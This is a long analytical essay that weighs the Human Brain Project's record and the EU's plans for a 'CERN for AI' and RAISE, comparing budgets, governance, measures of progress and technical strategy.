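The 2024 assessment is strongly positive, crediting the HBP with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and a transformative effect on several fields. There are reasons to discount some of this praise. The directorate that had funded the HBP also commissioned the assessment, and its director-general appointed the five panel members, all of whom had taken part in the Commission's earlier reviews of the project. The panel relied on the HBP's reports and brochures, the Commission's own reviews, and interviews with people inside the consortium. The assessment names three of these interviewees and no critics. It was also carelessly edited. It dates the mediation report to 2014, a year early, and its appendix describes the exercise as an evaluation of "the GF", presumably the Graphene Flagship.

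Their main numerical measure was a set of 15 performance indicators, and the HBP exceeded its targets on nine. The HBP had chosen the indicators itself, and it did best on those that counted institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Such indicators can show that a platform has users, but not that anyone understands the brain better.

The paper treats the simulation aim leniently. It quotes the proposal's phrase about emulating the brain's capabilities, but identifies the project's specific objective as an infrastructure for collecting, sharing and modelling brain data, and concludes that the HBP achieved it. It never says outright that the promised simulation failed to appear, though it does concede that cell-level models of large networks need more computing resources than most researchers have, and that the virtual brain models cannot yet represent cognition.

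The panel is more candid in its chapters on individual fields than in its summary, and those chapters are more useful. It found that early research on cognition produced "no major breakthroughs", mainly because it made little use of the HBP's other resources. The work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented", and few of its products had reached EBRAINS. In robotics, the consortium never developed an overall strategic view of the research. These criticisms carry more weight than the panel's praise because the panel was so sympathetic to the project.

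They also support what the HBP's critics told Scientific American in 2023. Frégnac, who was still a member, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen who had left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who had never belonged to the project, said it lacked a list of reasonable questions to answer. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, partly disagreed. He defended gathering data without a hypothesis when the way forward is uncertain, and he considered EBRAINS a valuable tool.

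### Failed by which standard?

The HBP failed to fulfill the promise made in 2009, as Ed Yong's 2019 article in The Atlantic said, and nothing in the project's last four years changed that. But the article is a poor guide to the project's results, because Yong wrote it before the HBP had joined its platforms together and just as the epilepsy trial was starting.

The HBP did much better when judged against its revised plan, or against the modest wording of the 2012 proposal. It built the infrastructure, opened it to outsiders and kept it running after the grant ended, for about 60 per cent of the announced budget. Its weak point was integration, which was the main argument for having one large project. As late as 2023, Jirsa said the robotics work had "zero link" to the clinical group.

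The signatories of the open letter had asked for a different comparison, with ordinary grants. *EU awards €500 million to 48 teams tackling major scientific challenges* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the European Research Council gave out that sum in November 2026, a little over €10 million per team. At that price, the EU's €406 million would have paid for about 39 teams, though nobody knows what they would have found. The HBP's more than 500 researchers produced 3,137 publications and 12 granted patents, but the assessment does not compare their output with that of similar scientists on other grants.

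Pipa and colleagues argue that smaller projects could not have brought so many disciplines together. The neuromorphic work supports this, since the HBP gave chip designers, theorists and programmers a reason to work on the same machines. The epilepsy work supports it less well. The software for simulating whole brains had already been published in 2013, and the trial began before the HBP had assembled its EBRAINS platform, though Jirsa told Scientific American that he could not have done the work outside EBRAINS. A large shared atlas probably needed long-term, central funding. Much of the rest, including the separate studies of perception, memory and ageing, looks like work that ordinary grants already support.

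### Was Markram only too early?

Markram's own project, Blue Brain, closed in December 2024, after nearly twenty years, without a complete simulated rodent brain. Someone could still argue that he was right about the method and wrong about the date, but Blue Brain's record does not support that defence.

Other groups have made real progress. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model of about 125,000 neurons, most of a fruit fly's brain, in Nature. The model's neurons are very simple and differ mainly in their connections, which the team took from an electron-microscope map of a real fly's brain. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and help the fly to feed. Experiments on living flies agreed with many of these predictions.

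In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. This is much closer to Markram's style of modelling. But it came eleven years after the date he had given for a complete rodent brain, covers only the cortex, and has under 5 per cent as many neurons as a rat's brain. The team showed that a computer can run such a network, but not that the network does what a mouse's cortex does.

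The two results suggest that Markram underestimated the data problem more than the computing problem. The fly model works as well as it does, despite its crude neurons, because researchers had already mapped the fly's wiring. No such map exists for a whole mouse or human brain. Even a complete map would leave out much of what a modeller needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, therefore treats recording the activity of living brains as a separate task from mapping their structure and building the models.

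None of this settles whether whole brain emulation is possible. The HBP is only weak evidence against it, because the project never tried to copy a particular brain cell by cell. Its failure counts against a ten-year timetable and against starting to build before the measurements exist. The fly model is modest evidence in favour, at least for small brains and simple behaviour, but it does not learn, and predicting a feeding reflex is much easier than reproducing everything an animal does. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that nobody can build an exact model of a human brain today, but that he could not rule it out for the future. He also asked whether the modeller should stop at cells, parts of cells or molecules, which neuroscientists still cannot answer for human thought and memory.

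## How well does the comparison with a "CERN for AI" hold?

The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than the current plans. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) traced it to the American scientist Gary Marcus, who called in 2017 for a laboratory with CERN's level of funding that would share its results globally. The idea entered EU politics in July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN".

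### The plans and their budgets

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a detailed plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, within a range of €30–35 billion. About €24.5 billion would buy, connect and house 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors at no more than five sites, and €4.5 billion would pay for 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues chose that number of processors to match the leading companies in 2026, so a laboratory that started now would need a new estimate.

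*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then designs an institution around that budget. The institution would aim to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI (systems that can handle many kinds of task) and to speed up useful applications. Member governments would control it, and research directors would run separate programmes lasting five to seven years.

In November 2025, the Commission launched a much smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). It intends to keep von der Leyen's promise through RAISE, which links existing facilities across Europe and has €107 million in research grants at its core, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE was still in its pilot phase on 31 August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting scientists to advise it (ERA Portal Austria, *Call for experts for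 RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon*, 2026). The Commission is planning large computing centres separately, as AI "gigafactories".

The table compares the CFG plan with the HBP and two other EU flagships. The figures for the other two flagships come from the Swiss research magazine Horizons.

| Project | Total budget | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | €607 million | 2013–2023 | €61 million |
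| Graphene Flagship | €1 billion | 2013–2027 (planned) | €71 million |
| Quantum Flagship | €7.5 billion, including national programmes | 2018–2028 | €750 million |
| CFG's CERN for AI | €31.5 billion | three years | €10.5 billion |

CFG's laboratory would spend the equivalent of the HBP's ten-year budget about every three weeks. Its staff alone would cost some 25 times as much per year as the whole HBP. A failure would therefore be far more expensive, but the difference in size also makes the HBP weak evidence about how such an organisation would work. RAISE, at €107 million, is much closer in scale to the HBP, which the Commission granted €89 million for 2016 to 2018.

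### Who brings up the HBP?

Explicit comparisons between the HBP and a CERN for AI appear to be rare. Writers who mention the HBP in connection with European AI do so for quite different purposes.

An article in Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, contrasts the HBP with DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, mentioned the HBP as a competitor in a 2015 profile and later won a Nobel Prize for work on protein folding. The article also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2012 that the HBP's designers had "no clue" how to make such a large system learn.

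The author, however, is arguing against the belief that Europe lags because its governments spend too little on research. Public research spending is about 0.74 per cent of GDP in Europe and 0.69 per cent in the United States, while business spending is 1.3 per cent in Europe and 2.4 per cent in the United States. The author does not mention a CERN for AI, but supports a European version of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Petropoulos and colleagues also base their design on DARPA, so the HBP's critic and the advocates of a CERN for AI want similar reforms.

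DeepMind is one unusually successful company, so its record is weak evidence about private research in general. Petropoulos and colleagues even cite the company in support of their plan, because its founders set out to "solve intelligence" without a detailed roadmap.

Hinton's objection is more useful. AI developers usually start with a network of simple units and a procedure that adjusts the connections to reduce errors, so the network's abilities come from training. Markram's realistic simulated cells did not provide a way to train the network, and Hinton saw this before the Commission chose the HBP.

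Stix views the HBP much more favourably, listing it beside CERN as a possible model for large AI collaborations. *Oversold Science*, published at Futurism, instead uses the HBP as a warning about scientific hype in general.

Neither CFG report mentions the HBP. This is surprising, because Petropoulos and colleagues thank Pawel Swieboda, the HBP's former director general and now a fellow at CFG, for his advice. Their cautionary example is EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023.

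A full argument against a CERN for AI based on the HBP would combine five complaints: that the Commission backed one man's vision, that nobody had agreed how to measure progress, that the applicants exaggerated to win the money, that the people who distributed the money also received it, and that everything depended on one technical approach. Some of these complaints apply to AI better than others.

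### One person's vision

The Commission let scientists propose the subjects of its first two flagships, but according to Horizons, it chose the subjects of its later large programmes itself and then invited project proposals. In the Quantum Flagship's first round, 140 consortia applied and 20 received funding. This approach gave the Commission more control over the subject and made it less dependent on any one group of scientists.

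The American BRAIN Initiative also had high-level political backing, and President Obama mentioned it in his State of the Union address in February 2013, days after the Commission announced the HBP. But Modic and Feldman describe the initiative as highly decentralised, and trace its scientific plan to a 2011 workshop backed by the Allen, Gatsby and Kavli foundations. No single scientist had Markram's position. Modic and Feldman were writing in 2017, too early to judge which approach would produce better science, but the initiative shows that a government could fund large-scale brain research without giving one consortium control.

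Petropoulos and colleagues would divide the work among programme directors, each of whom would have three months to develop a plan and defend it before independent experts. This is a better safeguard than the HBP had. The design is weaker at the top, because the executive director would appoint the director of research, who would appoint the experts who evaluate the programmes. The HBP's mediators had criticised Markram for supervising the people meant to advise him. CFG's design at least adds two outside boards that report directly to the member governments, which would make it harder for the executive director to hide a failing programme.

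### How would anyone measure progress?

The Human Genome Project had a much clearer endpoint than the HBP. Modic and Feldman cite John Horgan's argument that biologists had deciphered the genetic code decades before they began sequencing the genome, whereas neuroscientists had no comparable understanding of how the brain represents information. Celera Genomics, a private company, was able to start competing with the project in 1998 only because everyone agreed on what a sequenced genome was.

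CERN's physicists can check whether a new collider reaches its intended energy, even though they cannot know what they will discover with it. Pouget, who helped organise the open letter, told Horizons that large physics facilities often justify their cost. His example was LIGO, a detector that cost around €1 billion and let physicists observe gravitational waves for the first time.

Developers of large AI models can also measure their progress. Juijn and colleagues point to scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. These laws help developers estimate how much better a larger model will perform before they build it. Markram had nothing similar, and nobody could estimate how much more a simulation of a million neurons would explain than one of 31,000. Hinton's objection also does not apply to these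 AI models, because they do learn.

This is a strong reply in defence of a laboratory that wants to build a large model, but companies already build such models, whereas CERN has no commercial rivals of this kind. Juijn and colleagues noted in 2024 that Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter, so CFG's three-year budget would cover less than two quarters of that spending. They therefore advise the EU to concentrate on making AI trustworthy rather than compete with American companies at their current methods.

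### Trustworthy AI as a goal

That mission is closer to the HBP's open-ended aim of understanding the brain. Juijn and colleagues themselves call trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem. They adopt a broad definition from the EU's ethics guidelines, under which a system must be safe, robust and secure, a diverse range of people must help shape it, and its provider must be accountable. No single test could cover all of this. Even on safety, a model can pass every available test and then behave badly in a situation nobody tried. Markram's team had a similar problem. Its block of cortex produced realistic spikes, but this did not show that the block could perceive or remember.

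Some of the research CFG suggests has clearer goals. A mathematical guarantee about a system's outputs either holds or does not, and researchers can count how often a model invents facts. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is harder to judge, and Juijn and colleagues compare it to neuroscience. But AI researchers can read every number inside their own model, change any of them and run the model again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain. A laboratory for trustworthy AI would therefore largely avoid the shortage of measurements that defeated Markram, though it would still lack a theory of which measurements matter.

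Petropoulos and colleagues would require every programme to set success measures and checkpoints before it begins, but they suggest that the institution as a whole could succeed even if only a tenth of its programmes did. That may be sensible for risky research, but it would make failure hard to recognise, because a badly chosen set of programmes could look much like a well-chosen but risky one for years. The timing adds to the problem, because the programmes would last five to seven years and the initial budget only three, so governments would have to decide whether to continue before the first programmes had finished.

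Petropoulos and colleagues also want the institution to strengthen Europe's economy and security "from day one". The HBP had both a scientific and an industrial purpose too, and its managers ended up with performance indicators that measured the use of its platform more than what it learned about the brain. A CERN for AI could also drift towards products that are easy to count. Petropoulos and colleagues anticipate this and would reserve at least a quarter of the resources for foundational research.

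### Promising the moon

Frégnac told Horizons that the HBP was typical of an "economy of promises". He said applicants may have to "promise the moon" to win a flagship competition, even when they are not going there.

The Graphene Flagship, the other winner, has a much better reputation. Its director, Jari Kinaret, told Horizons that every €10 million had produced around 150 publications and more than 13 patent applications, over ten times the Commission's target for patents. The HBP produced about 52 publications per €10 million of its total funding. The comparison is rough because publishing habits differ between fields and the graphene figures come from the project's own director. Modic and Feldman note that the Graphene Flagship never faced scrutiny as detailed as the HBP did. It had produced 15 companies, but Kinaret did not know whether any had made a profit, and the heavily advertised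 electronics were taking longer than expected.

Even so, the graphene researchers had promised many uses for a material that already existed, so they could succeed with some and fail with others. Partial success was much harder to recognise in Markram's case, because he had promised one spectacular result. The competition encouraged exaggeration, but it did not require every winner to stake its reputation on a single achievement.

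CFG's promises are as broad as the HBP's were. Juijn and colleagues write that trustworthy European AI could help with economic competitiveness, security and the governance of technology "in one sweep", and that their institution could spark a "European technological renaissance". The Commission has also made large claims for RAISE, its smaller scheme. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said that RAISE aims to outpace the United States and China in AI for science. The HBP's broad promises are relevant here because politicians are again considering a large research budget partly as a remedy for Europe's industrial weakness.

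Juijn and colleagues argue that if the EU has started too late, it could recover most of its investment by renting the processors to companies and academics. But Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so the hardware would lose its value quickly. They also recommend telling the public that many programmes may fail, which Markram never did when he advertised a simulated brain.

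### Who would distribute the money?

At the HBP, members of the board that distributed the money benefited from its decisions. CFG's proposal would give the highest authority to representatives of the member governments and allow companies only an advisory role. It would also have two expert boards, one to audit the institution's work against its mission and the other to audit its safety and security. Managers could not interfere with the published parts of the mission audits.

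This would reduce the scientists' conflicts of interest, but governments have interests too. Their voting power would depend partly on how much they had paid. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with too much influence might favour projects that help their domestic industries, so they would limit governments to major strategic decisions, much as the European Space Agency separates its council from its director general. Companies could still pay for particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property, which would give them influence over the research even without a vote.

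### One technical route

The Quantum Flagship's first projects included two quantum computers, one using superconducting circuits and the other trapped ions. The HBP's founders did not back a second approach to simulating a brain. CFG's plan is closer to the Quantum Flagship because it would run three to ten research programmes in parallel. Possible subjects include interpretability, systems with provable limits on their behaviour, and combinations of neural networks with explicit logical rules.

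The plan is much more varied than the HBP in its science, but less so in its spending. Data centres account for nearly four-fifths of the €31.5 billion, so most of the money would go into one kind of hardware. Juijn and colleagues argue that any successful approach will need a lot of computing power, which is plausible given how AI has developed. But Petropoulos and colleagues point out that researchers may avoid ideas that need unusual chips because those chips do not yet exist. A laboratory with 200,000 Nvidia processors would give its researchers a further reason to prefer ideas that run well on them.

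### A central laboratory or another consortium?

Supporters of a CERN for AI can also reply that the HBP was very unlike CERN, which brings physicists from many countries to shared machines. Modic and Feldman call the HBP highly centralised, which is true of its leadership, but its researchers worked in more than a hundred institutions and often had little to do with one another.

Juijn and colleagues argue that the EU already spreads its AI money too widely. They cite a project in which 16 countries share less than €100 million to train language models, and propose gathering the researchers in a single hub. The HBP's trouble in connecting its parts supports their argument. But in the later blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues spread some of the programmes across partner institutions, partly so that more countries would benefit from hosting research. This would make the plan easier for governments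 to accept but harder to coordinate. Petropoulos and colleagues would employ "systems engineers" to connect the programmes, as DARPA does.

Their institution would also differ from CERN by keeping its most sensitive research secret and selling access to some of its models. Petropoulos and colleagues reject CERN's legal form, an organisation founded by treaty, because it would take too long to set up. They prefer the type of EU partnership used for EuroHPC, which began operating within ten months of being proposed. CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, whereas CFG has costed only three. CERN's success, like the HBP's failure, is therefore only limited evidence of how CFG's plan would turn out.

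RAISE resembles the HBP more closely. It is a "virtual institute" whose members stay where they are, and the Commission funds it through research grants. OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) describes a supporting project that coordinates five areas, from fundamental physics to the humanities, through a "bottom-up approach". The HBP's difficulty in getting separate groups to build something together is therefore a more immediate warning for RAISE than for CFG's laboratory. However, RAISE has a much smaller budget, and the Commission has not tied it to one scientist's theory or to a single result by a fixed date.
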